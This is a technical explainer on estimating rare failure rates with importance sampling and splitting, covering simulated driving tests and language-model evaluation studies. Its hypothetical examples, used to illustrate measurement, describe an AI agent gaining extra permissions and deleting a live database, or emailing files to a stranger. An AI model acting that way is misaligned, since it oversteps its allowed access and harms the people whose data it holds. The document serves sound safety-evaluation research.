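Here, "typical" means typical of failures under the original distribution. In the example, that is a leak with a weight of 900, so the tester needs far more than 9 million runs. For plain sampling, where every weight is 1, the figure is 10,000. An earlier approximate threshold from Chatterjee and Diaconis, based on an average of logarithms, gives about 1.5 million runs here, but a test of that size would still have an 86% chance of containing no leak. Beh and colleagues also show that observing many failures is necessary but doesn't guarantee a good estimate. The tester in the example observes about 500 failures.

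This tester could at least notice that only about one of the 1,000 runs had no timeout. When a test has hundreds of variables, missing combinations are much harder to spot, and an automatic search can skip them unintentionally. In the braking example, the tested car might also crash when the car ahead speeds up unusually sharply, perhaps because the tested car follows it through a red light. If this takes a speed-up of 3.8 standard deviations, it happens 7.2 times in 100,000, more than twice as often as the crashes from braking. But a search that has moved the curve to hard braking would almost never draw such a case.

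Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, tested this on an artificial problem with two separate regions of failure and a known answer. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one region. Its estimates were consistently about 50% too low, but its reported relative error was below 5% in almost every case. The method performed well with two bell curves, but the researchers knew in advance that there were two regions.

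### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

Red-teaming means deliberately searching for inputs that make a system fail. If a red-teamer gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, the chatbot can clearly do so, but Yang and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish how often the failure happens. Whether the red-teamer needed three attempts or three thousand, we still don't know how often ordinary users write such a prompt.

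To turn a search into an estimate, the tester has to know how likely the search was to try each input and how likely that input is in real use. A program that draws its inputs at random can record how likely it was to choose each one, even if it adapts as it goes, but a person who thinks up prompts can't. For most prompts, nobody knows how likely users are to write that particular sentence. The probability of a language model's answer to a given prompt is easier to find, because the model assigns a probability to each possible answer.

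A method that finds failures quickly can still estimate their rate poorly. Uesato and colleagues note that the fastest way to find one failure is to test the single riskiest condition repeatedly. But an estimate has to cover all conditions that lead to failure. The proposal with the forced timeouts finds a deletion after two runs on average, which is excellent for a developer trying to find and fix a bug, but it misses nine tenths of the failure rate.

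### What simulated driving and control experiments found

O'Kelly and colleagues simulated six cars on a 2 km stretch of California highway. One car was under test, and the other five drove according to models trained on recorded traffic. The researchers used the cross-entropy method to change about 500 variables, including the cars' starting positions and speeds and the other drivers' behavior. They counted a run as dangerous if the time to a collision fell below a threshold. For one driving program, they compared the results at four thresholds with a reference of 1.3 million plain runs. The table gives dangerous runs per 100,000, with standard errors.

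| Reference rate | Importance sampling, 100,000 runs | Plain sampling, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 ± 0.3 | 2.0 ± 0.9 | 2.0 ± 1.4 |
| 8.1 ± 0.8 | 6.6 ± 1.5 | 10.0 ± 3.2 |
| 133 ± 3 | 108 ± 10 | 132 ± 12 |
| 186 ± 4 | 164 ± 14 | 185 ± 14 |

Importance sampling was more precise for the rare events and made little difference for the most common ones. Three of its four estimates are below the reference rate, and the one in the third row is about 2.5 standard errors too low. This could be chance, especially because all four estimates come from the same runs, but missed failures would produce the same pattern.

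The comparison also leaves out the 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000) used to find the proposal. In the top row, plain sampling would have needed about 250,000 runs, half that number, to match the precision of importance sampling. Importance sampling compared better with plain sampling for a second driving program, which steered by camera images. The researchers used 20,000 runs to find a proposal and 50,000 to estimate the rate. At the strictest threshold, plain sampling would have needed about 320,000 runs for the same precision.

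Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested a car on a simulated race track and a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. They predicted which starting conditions were risky from data collected earlier in each system's training, when it failed more often. This assumes that the finished system fails in similar situations. They used the predictions to find failures and to estimate how often failures happen.

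| Task | Driving, plain sampling | Driving, guided | Humanoid, plain sampling | Humanoid, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate the rate within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The top row gives the median over five versions of each system, and the bottom row gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of success. Guidance made finding a humanoid failure about 3,100 times faster but estimating the failure rate only 34 times faster, because an estimate must cover all the ways the humanoid can fall. There is good evidence that the estimates did cover them. The researchers repeated the estimates many times and compared them with reference rates from 5 million plain runs for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. If the proposal had neglected a common kind of failure, most of the estimates would have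 been too low.

Problems with many variables are harder because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all the decisions the tester changed. If each changed decision increases the average squared weight by 1%, 100 of them increase it 2.7-fold and 1,000 about 21,000-fold. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoided much of this growth by changing fewer than 2% of the decisions made near the tested car. In their simulated highway traffic, nearly all cars behaved like the human drivers in recorded data. At critical moments, the program made one nearby car more likely to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. It chose these moves by multiplying how often people make them by the predicted chance of a crash.

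Feng and colleagues estimated the crash rates of two driving programs with a 30% margin of error. The first took 87,400 simulated drives of 400 meters instead of 43.9 million, about 500 times fewer. The second took 23,200 instead of 141 million, about 6,000 times fewer. They decided when an estimate was precise enough from the observed spread, the measure that Chatterjee and Diaconis warn about. But for the second program, they also checked directly that the method had not neglected any of five types of crash. The rate for each type agreed with plain simulation within the margin of error.

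The same group published a faster method in 2023. Mcity, the University of Michigan's center for testing automated vehicles, explains that the researchers removed the uneventful stretches from the driving data and trained the surrounding cars only on dangerous moments. They then drove a real car on test tracks among virtual traffic and found evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The time these methods save depends on how well the tester predicts the tested car's behavior. Later work tries to adapt the methods to each car. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adapts the simulated traffic, and *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) adapts the calculation of the crash rate.

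All these rates apply to the simulated traffic. Feng and colleagues used data from highways in daylight and dry weather, and they did not test whether the car could recognize what was around it. Both their method and the plain simulation they checked it against would miss a crash caused by fog.

### Protecting against missed failures

The simplest protection is to draw some of the runs from the original distribution. If half the runs come from it, no run can have a weight above 2, because Q(x) is at least half of P(x). In the file agent example, this greatly improves the chance of seeing a leak, but only in a large test.

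| Number of runs | Chance of seeing no leak, proposal alone | Chance of seeing no leak, half original |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 64% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 1% |

With 1,000 runs, the tester will still usually report a tenth of the true rate with a small standard error. But the 500 or so ordinary runs give a separate upper limit of 0.6% by the rule of three, and the tester should report that too. Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling alongside importance sampling and using the plain estimate if plain sampling finds at least several failures. At worst, this doubles the number of runs.

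Feng and colleagues mixed in the original distribution at each critical moment. They tried shares of 10%, 30% and 50%, and recommended 50% as a good compromise. At that share, the weight for each changed decision is at most 2. These weights multiply, so a drive with ten changed decisions could in theory have a weight of up to 1,024.

Mixing several proposals works better if the tester knows which situations lead to failures. Suppose the tester discovers that leaks happen when two customers share a name, and designs a second proposal that raises the probability of a leak to 0.5. With half of the runs from each proposal, 1,000 runs will contain about 250 deletions and 250 leaks. The estimate will then be close to the true 10 in 100,000, with a relative error of about 5%. The tester has to calculate each weight from the run's probability under the mixture. If they used its probability under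 only the proposal that produced it, a leak from the timeout proposal would still have a weight of 900.

To discover such failures, a developer can run independent searches that start from different conditions or use different methods, and can have separate teams run them. If a search finds a new kind of failure, the earlier proposal was incomplete. Finding nothing new is weaker evidence that the proposal was complete, because the searches may share a blind spot. For example, if every team relies on the same simulator, none of them will find a failure that the simulator can't produce.

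Arief and colleagues more cautiously estimate an upper bound that includes unexplored regions. They assume that if a scenario causes a crash, any scenario more extreme in every respect does too. If a car copes with hard braking at a short distance, for example, it must also cope with gentler braking at a longer distance. Each safe run therefore rules out all milder scenarios, and the method counts everything not yet ruled out as a crash. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of this larger region. A neural network simplifies the region's outline, which in one test reduced the number of bell curves in the proposal from 5,644 to 42.

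The upper bound was always above the true probability on the artificial problem with two regions of failure, even though the method started with samples from the search that had found only one. The researchers also simulated a car following another for a minute. They estimate that judging whether the crash rate is below one in 100 million takes 1,000 runs, or about 400 seconds of computing, while plain sampling would take 3.7 months.

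The guarantee depends on the assumption about extreme scenarios, so it would not hold for a car that fails to detect pedestrians only at exactly 30 km/h. The assumption is also hard to apply to prompts, which have no obvious order from mild to extreme.

Without such an order, a tester can still get an upper bound by adding the original probability of everything they have not explored to the estimate. In the file agent example, runs without a timeout make up 99.998% of normal use, but the test included only about one of them in its 1,000 runs. The upper bound would be nearly 100%, which is useless as an estimate of the failure rate, but the tester could see from it that they had hardly examined normal use.

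## Importance sampling with language models

A language model can fail rarely for two reasons. One prompt in a million might make it fail every time, or every prompt might make it fail once in a million answers. The failure rate is the same, but a tester who wants to make failures common has to draw different prompts in the first case and different answers in the second. The importance weight of a run covers both:

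weight = P(prompt) / Q(prompt) × P(answer given prompt) / Q(answer given prompt).

P is the probability in normal use, and Q is the probability under the proposal distribution. If the tester changes only the prompts, the second fraction equals 1, and if they change only the answers, the first fraction equals 1.

### Why weights vary so much for text

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The weight of an answer is therefore also a product, with one factor per token, so small mismatches at individual tokens compound over the length of the answer.

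Yang and colleagues split the error of an estimate into two parts, and their formula shows how much this matters. If a share r of the proposal's answers fail, and D is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their mean, then N answers give

relative error = √( ((1 + D) / r − 1) / N ).

A proposal raises r by making failures more common, and raises D by favoring some failures over others. Suppose 30% of the proposal's answers fail, and its probability for each token of a failing answer is 10% too high or 10% too low, equally often.

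| Length of answer | D | Relative error with 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.57 | 6.5% |
| 500 tokens | 88 | 55% |
| 5,000 tokens | 3 × 10¹⁹ | over 300 million times the true rate |

In the bottom row, a tester would almost never see the enormous weights that cause that error, so nearly every estimate would be much too low.

A good proposal is also hard to design by hand. A simulated car's braking can follow a bell curve with an adjustable mean, but text has no comparably simple parameter to adjust. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten tokens. Researchers therefore use the tested model to find a proposal, either by following its gradients or by altering a copy of it.

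### Rare inputs to a model that always answers the same way

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the case where only the input is random. They used three small transformer language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model scored every possible next token and always output the one with the highest score. A "failure" meant outputting a particular target token, such as an unusual word.

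The inputs were strings of 21 to 34 tokens from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, and English or Spanish words. The researchers drew each token independently, so they knew the exact probability of every input. For nearly every combination of model and distribution, they picked 256 targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

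Each method could call the model about 65,000 times (2¹⁶). With that many calls, plain sampling would usually produce no failures even for the most common targets. The reference rates came from 4.3 billion samples (2³²). A failure with a rate of one in a billion would appear only about four times in those samples, so the reference rates for the rarest targets have a relative error of nearly 50%.

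The first of their two importance-sampling methods starts with inputs from the original distribution. It uses the model's gradient to estimate how much each token, at each position, would raise the target's score. It then multiplies the token's original probability by

e^(estimated effect / T),

where a lower T makes the change more extreme. The method draws new inputs from the changed distribution, estimates the effects again, and repeats this for 256 batches. The tokens remain independent, so the weights are easy to calculate. But this method can't represent combinations. If the target's score is high only when the last two tokens are the same, no single token looks important.

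The second method scores the whole input, and aims to draw inputs in proportion to

P(input) × e^(target's score / T).

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the researchers used the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step, the algorithm uses the gradient to propose replacing one token, then accepts or rejects the replacement by a rule that makes the walk visit each input in proportion to its probability in the long run. This method needed about 50% more model calls than the first because the researchers had to discard the early part of each walk, which still depends on the starting point.

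Both methods depend on T. The researchers chose T using targets with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, which are easier to check. Testers could also choose T using the more common real failures, as long as these resemble the rare ones.

### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

An ordinary squared error is useless here. If the true rate is one in a billion, an estimate of zero has almost no squared error, and neither does an estimate of one in a million. Dividing the error by the true rate before squaring it helps, but not enough, as the second column of this table shows:

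| Estimate | Squared relative error | Itakura-Saito loss | Error in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 9,801 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 10 times too high | 81 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 10 times too low | 0.81 | 6.7 | 1 |
| 100 times too low | 0.98 | 94 | 2 |
| Zero | 1 | infinite | infinite |

Wu and Hilton used the Itakura-Saito loss, which for a true rate p and an estimate q is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

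The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimated and true rates, and it penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates. It is also a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best on average by reporting the rate they actually expect. If a failure rate is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in 10 million, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is the average, about 5 in a million. If the loss were the squared error of the logarithm, the best estimate would be one in a million, which would understate the expected number of incidents fivefold.

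The loss is undefined for an estimate of zero, and the methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using the formula a × estimateᶜ + b. For each method and distribution, they chose a, b and c to minimize the loss on targets other than the one being scored. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it uses the true rates of those other targets, which someone testing a real system wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a family of proper scores that can handle zeros directly.

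### Which method did best

The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. "Best constant" means giving the same estimate for every target. Plain sampling does roughly the same after the adjustment, because nearly all its raw estimates are zero.

| Model | Best constant | Gradient-based | Metropolis-Hastings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
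| 4 layers | 2.62 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Both methods beat plain sampling at every model size, and on average they also beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which extrapolates from the model's internal activity. The gradient-based method got worse as the models grew. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

The errors are still large. When the researchers scored the methods by the squared error of the logarithm instead, the best constant was typically off by a factor of 14 on the four-layer model, and Metropolis-Hastings by a factor of about 5. Results also varied a lot between distributions. On the same model, the Metropolis-Hastings loss was 0.55 for prompts with a repeating pattern but 2.30 for strings of capitalized words from Python code, where the best constant scored 2.49. A tester with a new kind of input couldn't tell in advance how well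 the method would work.

Importance sampling can also fail completely, because it has to find failures before it can weight them. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number that looks random. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

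The experiment is also simpler than any real safety test. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about a single token could just block it. Real prompts also don't consist of independent tokens, though a language model that imitates users could supply prompts with known probabilities. The samplers were fairly basic, and *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary by the Alignment Research Center, where the work was done, says that more advanced methods might have done better.

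### Rare answers to a fixed request

Angell and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the request is fixed and the answer is random. They used less safe variants of the tested model as proposals. For each harmful request, they sampled answers from a variant, used the grader to identify the harmful ones, and weighted those in the usual way to estimate how often the tested model would answer harmfully.

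The less safe variant needs to produce the same harmful answers as the tested model, in roughly the same proportions, but it can otherwise behave differently. A variant that departs further from the tested model gives more harmful answers, but they are also more likely to be ones the tested model would hardly ever write. Both r and D in the formula therefore go up.

The researchers used two techniques to keep D down. They mixed the variant's probabilities with the original's at every token, which limits each token's factor in the weight, just as mixing limited the factor for each changed decision in the driving tests. They also let the variant write only the beginning of an answer and had the original model write the rest. The later tokens then each have a factor of exactly 1, so a long answer doesn't necessarily have a more variable weight than a short one. The second technique works best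 if the beginning largely determines whether the answer will be harmful.

They used a version of the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests to choose how far the variant should depart from the original, how much to mix and when to switch. They then used one proposal for all the requests. On every model they tried, this proposal had a lower error than variants that departed more or less from the original.

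### How well the accuracy tests support the method

Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched the results of 10,000 ordinary answers per request with 10 to 20 times fewer. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison doesn't include the work of choosing the proposal distribution.

The reference is unreliable for rare failures because 10,000 ordinary answers often include no harmful ones when the true rate is one in 10,000 or lower. The researchers left out requests whose reference was zero, which distorts the comparison. Suppose the true rate for a request is one in 100,000. There is a 90% chance that the reference is zero and the request drops out. Otherwise, the reference is at least one in 10,000, or ten times the true rate, so even a perfect estimate would look at least ten times too low. An estimate that missed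 nine tenths of the harmful answers would also look too low, so a low result could come from chance error in the reference or from a real flaw in the method.

The same data would allow a stronger check. If importance sampling estimates the probability of a harmful answer at about one in 100,000 for each of 50 requests, 500,000 ordinarily sampled answers to those requests should include about five harmful ones. Finding 30 would show that the method substantially underestimates the probability. The check has to include the requests that produced no harmful answers, and it tests only whether the estimates are right on average.

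Sampling from the less safe variant can miss the tested model's most common failures. Suppose most of the tested model's rare harmful answers begin with a long warning, and the variant almost never gives warnings. The variant would then produce plenty of harmful answers but almost none of the kind most common in the tested model, like the proposal that produced file deletions but no leaks.

The researchers also tested the method on harmless requests, using 20 leading questions each for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (invented facts). Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

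The requests were a fixed set chosen to cause trouble, so none of these results is a failure rate for ordinary traffic. Angell and colleagues suggest simulating ordinary users as a next step. A tester could then sample just one answer to each of many prompts, if the same proposal works for all of them.

### Training a proposal

Angell and colleagues can't build and choose a proposal without some examples of the failure, which are hard to get if it happens once in a billion answers. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem with Iterative Unalignment, which trains a copy of the tested model to produce the failure more often. The training signal doesn't require any failures to have occurred.

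For example, researchers might want to know how often GPT-2 uses the word "Sorceress" in the first 50 tokens of a story. At every step, the model assigns that word some probability, even if it then writes another. Researchers can train a copy of the model to raise this probability directly. A penalty keeps the copy's probabilities for every next token close to the original's, so that the copy doesn't learn to force the word into a few odd sentences. The strength of the penalty depends on the effective sample size. After training, the researchers freeze the copy, draw new texts from it and apply the usual importance weights.

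Penalizing the variation of the weights directly would be unreliable because, as with the file agent's leaks, the observed variation can look small exactly when the copy is missing important failures. The effective sample size has the same flaw, so Yang and colleagues use it only as rough feedback.

The researchers tested the method on 319 events, in GPT-2 and in Gemma-2, a model about 20 times larger. Most events were the appearance of one particular token, because they could calculate very accurate reference rates for these. To do so, they added up the probability the model gave to the token at each step of an ordinary run until it appeared. The average of this sum is exactly the probability that the token appears, and every run contributes to it. With about a million runs, the relative error for an event with a probability of 4 in a billion was 0.74%. Counting appearances in those runs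 would almost certainly have given zero.

### Large savings and rough estimates

Yang and colleagues asked how many runs each method needs for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true rate, p. Plain sampling needs about 3/p runs, by the rule of three.

For texts of 50 tokens and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, plain sampling from GPT-2 needed about 92 million runs, and the trained proposal needed about 1,100. Training each proposal took another 38,400 runs. Including training, importance sampling used about 37 minutes of computing time per event, compared with 25 days for plain sampling, so it was about 950 times as efficient. The advantage was larger for shorter texts and smaller at stricter levels of accuracy, but the average for events of this rarity stayed above 800-fold at all three text lengths tested.

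With 128 runs after training, the 95th percentile of the estimates' error averaged about 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16, for the rarest events. If such an estimate puts a failure rate at one in 100 million, the expected number of failures in a billion runs is 10, but it could be as low as 0.6 or as high as 160. That is precise enough to show that the rate is below one in a million, but not to compare two models whose rates differ by a factor of three.

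Events with several parts were harder. In these, three particular tokens had to appear in a ten-token text, either in a set order or in any order.

| Event | Probability | Runs with plain sampling | Runs after training | Efficiency including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "people" in order | 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in order | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
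| "the", "was", "village" in any order | 1 in 12,400 | 37,162 | 640 | 0.56 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 1 in 269,000 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 times |

Counting training, plain sampling was more efficient for the more common events. The any-order events needed more runs because three tokens can appear in six orders, and the proposal has to cover all of them. Without counting training, importance sampling was about 40 to 110 times more efficient than plain sampling for three-token events with probabilities around one in 10,000. That is not far from the 10-fold to 20-fold gains that Angell and colleagues found for harmful answers of similar rarity. Much of the gap between the two papers' headline figures comes from how rare the events were, since the number of samples plain sampling needs grows in proportion to rarity.

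Other methods did worse on these tests. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a random walk through possible texts that repeatedly cuts a text at a random point and rewrites the rest. Yang and colleagues ran it with somewhat more compute than their own method. It gave good estimates for events with probabilities down to about one in 100,000 but never found the three rarer events. It could miss them and still pass the standard check on whether such walks have run long enough. A simple version of one of the more advanced samplers that ARC mentions was slightly less efficient than plain sampling. These results come from the developers of a competing method, who didn't tune the random walk for each event.

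### Why they measured the error in orders of magnitude

Yang and colleagues first considered the mean squared relative error, a common choice for comparing estimators. Its problem, visible in the table of scores, is that no underestimate can score worse than 1. With 128 runs and a true rate of one in 100 million, plain sampling has a mean squared relative error of about 780,000, almost all of it from the rare batch that happens to contain a failure. A program that always printed zero would score far better, with an error of 1. In one comparison, this measure showed the largest improvement for the event with the worst estimates, most of which were far too low.

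The measure is also unstable. When a proposal misses some failures, it produces rare but huge overestimates, which dominate the true average. The proposal looks excellent if the researchers repeat the estimate a hundred times and none of these overestimates occurs.

They therefore take the absolute value of log₁₀(estimate / true rate) for every repeated estimate and report the 95th percentile. A result of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the true rate. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, so the result is finite only if few estimates are zero.

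This measure ignores the worst 5% of estimates, so a method that is usually accurate but wrong by a factor of a million once in 30 tries can still score well. Unlike the Itakura-Saito loss, it also treats an estimate ten times too low the same as one ten times too high, although underestimating is more dangerous in a safety test. A study could report both measures, along with the share of estimates that are more than ten times too low.

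### Long runs by agents

Yang and colleagues tested texts of at most 50 tokens, but an agent that works for hours can write tens of thousands. The savings held up well between 10 and 50 tokens, which is weak evidence about runs a thousand times longer. Angell and colleagues didn't test models that reason before they answer. They note that the method still applies in principle if the grader looks only at the final answer, but the weight must then also include the probability of the reasoning, which may add thousands of factors.

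They also sketch an extension to multi-turn conversations with a simulated user. The simulated user behaves the same way under both distributions, so its messages cancel out of the weight, as would responses from an agent's tools. Only the tokens that the altered model writes affect the weight, so a tester could use that model for a few critical decisions and the original for everything else. The simulated driving tests kept their weights under control in this way.

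For agents, it may be easier to keep the model unchanged and change its surroundings, as in the example with the storage tool that times out. The weight then has one factor for each changed event instead of one for each token. The tester needs to know how often such events happen in real use. The approach also doesn't help if the failure comes from the model's unlucky choice of words in an ordinary situation.

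### Harms that depend on meaning

Checking whether a text helps someone commit a crime is harder than checking whether it contains "Sorceress", because the answer depends on the text's meaning, and people can express the same meaning in many ways. The results for tokens in any order suggest that a proposal will also find it harder to cover all of those ways. Yang and colleagues' method also needs a training signal for the harm, and they suggest using a step that the failure requires. For example, if the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, training could make the delete command more likely, whether or not the agent has the permissions. A signal this broad wastes some runs on harmless cases, but one that is too narrow is worse, because the proposal may undersample the failures that the signal leaves out.

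A single grading mistake can also greatly distort an importance sampling estimate. Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000 and half of the proposal's answers are refusals. The tested model almost always refuses, so each refusal has an average weight of about 2. If the grader wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000 answers, it adds about 0.002 to the estimate, which is 20 times the true rate. With only 1,000 answers, people can read every flagged one, ideally starting with those that have the largest weights.

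The final estimate is harder to check. Yang and colleagues got such precise references with a method that works only for events defined by tokens. For a harm with a rate of one in a billion, a reference would take too much computation, so researchers have to judge an estimate by the method's record on more common harms and on events defined by tokens. Agreement between two differently built proposals would add some support, unless both miss the same kind of answer.

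### Models with closed weights

Changing a model's answers requires a lot of access. Angell and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both use the model's weights (its internal parameters) to build a proposal. A tester who gets a proposal from elsewhere still needs the probability that the tested model gives to each answer. A developer can calculate this for its own model, but an outside tester who sees only the text of the replies can't. Angell and colleagues suggest that future methods might work with less access, such as the ability to supply the beginning of an answer and see the probabilities of the next tokens. Liu and colleagues' method samples only from the original model and needs no proposal, but it reads the model's internal activity.

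If the tester changes only the prompts, the weight depends on how likely each prompt is in real use and under the proposal, and the tested model's probabilities cancel. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find good prompts, but a search that uses only the replies could replace the gradients. The tester would still need a distribution that gives every prompt a known probability. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) identifies this as one of the two main obstacles to estimating rare behavior from outside. The other is that severe failures may be too rare to sample directly, so the paper approaches them through a series of less severe ones.

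## Splitting a rare failure into more common steps

In splitting, the tester starts many ordinary runs, drops most of those that are far from failing, and copies the ones that come close. The tester can then estimate a one-in-a-million failure rate by multiplying several rates of about one in ten, each of which takes few runs to measure. Unlike importance sampling, which makes failures common by changing the system or its inputs, splitting leaves both unchanged.

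### How splitting works

Suppose a simulated car hits the car ahead in one drive in a million. Before a crash, the gap between the cars has to fall below 10 meters, then below 5, and so on down to zero. The crash rate is therefore

P(crash) = P(gap < 10 m) × P(gap < 5 m, given < 10 m) × … × P(crash, given the last distance).

The tester doesn't have to choose the distances in advance, because the runs supply them:

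1. Simulate 1,000 drives and record the smallest gap in each.
2. Keep the 100 drives with the smallest gaps. The largest gap among these 100 becomes the threshold for this step.
3. Replace each survivor with ten copies and vary them, for example by slightly changing when the other drivers brake. Reject any change that takes the gap back above the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 100 of the 1,000 drives end in a crash.

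If the tester keeps a tenth of the drives at each of five steps, and a tenth of the last 1,000 crash, the estimated crash probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Estimating a step's probability q from n independent runs gives a squared relative error of (1 − q)/(qn), which is 0.009 here. The squared errors of the six steps add up to about 0.054, so the relative error of the final estimate is about 23%. Reaching that precision takes 6,000 drives, compared with about 18 million for plain sampling.

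| Number of steps | Probability of each step | Total runs for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 0.000001 | 18 million |
| 2 | 0.001 | 73,000 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 16,000 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 6,000 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 5,500 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 7,400 |

Each step is still a rare event if there are too few of them, but the noise from extra steps outweighs the savings if there are too many. At a crash rate of one in a billion, nine steps, each with a probability of 0.1, would need about 13,500 drives, while plain sampling would need 18 billion.

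These figures assume that all the runs in a step are independent, but each new set of 1,000 drives comes from only 100 survivors. If the copies stay so similar that 1,000 of them provide only as much information as 100 independent drives, the relative error rises from 23% to about 74%. Changing each copy many times makes them less alike, but every change requires another simulation, so the total can be far above 6,000.

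The estimator is unbiased if the thresholds are fixed and the copies follow the right distribution. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) stresses that researchers must separately check the reliability of versions that choose thresholds from the samples.

### Progress before failure

Splitting needs a score that measures progress toward the failure, like the gap between the cars. For an agent, the score could count milestones. Suppose an agent deletes a live database once in a million runs. One run in 100 obtains extra permissions, one in 100 of those connects to the live database, and one in 100 of those issues the delete command. The tester can save the state of the agent and its computer at each milestone, then restart from there with new random choices. With 10,000 runs at each of the three stages, the estimated failure rate would have a relative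 error of about 17% under ideal conditions.

However, the 10,000 second-stage runs start from only about 100 saved states. Suppose 1% of all such states always lead to the live database and the rest never do. Then there is a 37% chance that none of the saved states lead there, in which case no number of restarts from them would reveal the danger.

Sudden failures are even harder to measure. The agent in the importance sampling example deletes a file after a timeout in 1 of 100,000 runs, and leaks a file by emailing it to a stranger in 9 of 100,000. Suppose the tester scores each run by how slowly the storage tool responds, and the leaks happen without warning while the tool works normally. About 91% of the time, the first 1,000 runs contain no leak. All later runs are then copies of runs with a slow tool, so the estimate covers only the deletions and is a tenth of the true rate for both failures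 combined. If the first 1,000 runs do contain a leak and the tester keeps it, that leak adds 1 in 1,000 to the estimate, which is ten times the true combined rate. The whole procedure therefore gives about as much information about leaks as the first 1,000 runs alone.

The ideal score would be the probability that a run will end in failure, given what has happened so far. Yang and colleagues point out that this is circular, because before the model writes its first token, that probability is the failure rate the tester wants to find. A tester could train another model to predict it, but the training would require examples of failure, and only one ordinary run in a million fails.

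Testers therefore use substitutes such as severity. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* chooses severity thresholds from the samples and stops adding them once the next one would reach the target failure. The collected prompts and answers also show what the behavior looks like at each level. Severity works best as a substitute when severe failures are extreme versions of milder ones. For example, scoring how insulting an answer is would not show that a model was close to revealing a password.

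### From the Manhattan Project to image classifiers

John von Neumann had the idea of splitting during the Manhattan Project but did not publish it, according to *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020). Kahn and Harris described it in 1951. It then attracted little interest until the 1990s, when it became popular in chemistry and the study of networks.

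In 2001, Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published subset simulation, a method engineers use to estimate how rarely a structure or other system fails. Frédéric Cérou and Arnaud Guyader proposed adaptive multilevel splitting in 2007. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats these as two names for one method, in which the samples determine the thresholds.

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2019), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied splitting to image classifiers. They estimated how often random changes to an image would make a classifier violate a safety condition, using a score for how close each changed image came to a violation. Images suit splitting because a program can brighten a pixel very slightly and check whether the score changes. Text has no equally small change, since replacing one word can alter the meaning of a whole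 prompt. Researchers working on language models have therefore looked for other ways to vary the copies.

### Copying and merging unfinished texts

One way to split a rare failure into more common steps is to keep the beginning of a text and let the model write a new continuation. Liu and colleagues do this with Weighted Ensemble, a 1996 method first used to simulate how proteins bind to each other. The model writes many texts in parallel and pauses at regular intervals. At each pause, the program groups the unfinished texts by how they seem likely to end, then gives each group about the same number of texts.

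Suppose there are ten unfinished stories, each with a weight of 0.1. Nine look harmless and one looks as if it might turn toxic. The program assigns five places to the harmless-looking group and five to the suspicious story. It replaces the suspicious story with five copies, each with a weight of 0.02. It then draws five stories at random from the other nine and gives each a weight of 0.18, so the total weight is still 1. If two of the suspicious copies end up toxic and no other story does, the estimated rate of toxic stories is 0.04.

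The original model writes every token, so the weights don't come from comparing two models' probabilities, as importance weights do. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any way of grouping the texts, even a random one, so the grouping affects only the variance. As in stratified sampling, a group's contribution to the variance grows with its squared probability and the spread within it, and shrinks as the group receives more texts. The best groups therefore contain texts with similar chances of ending in failure.

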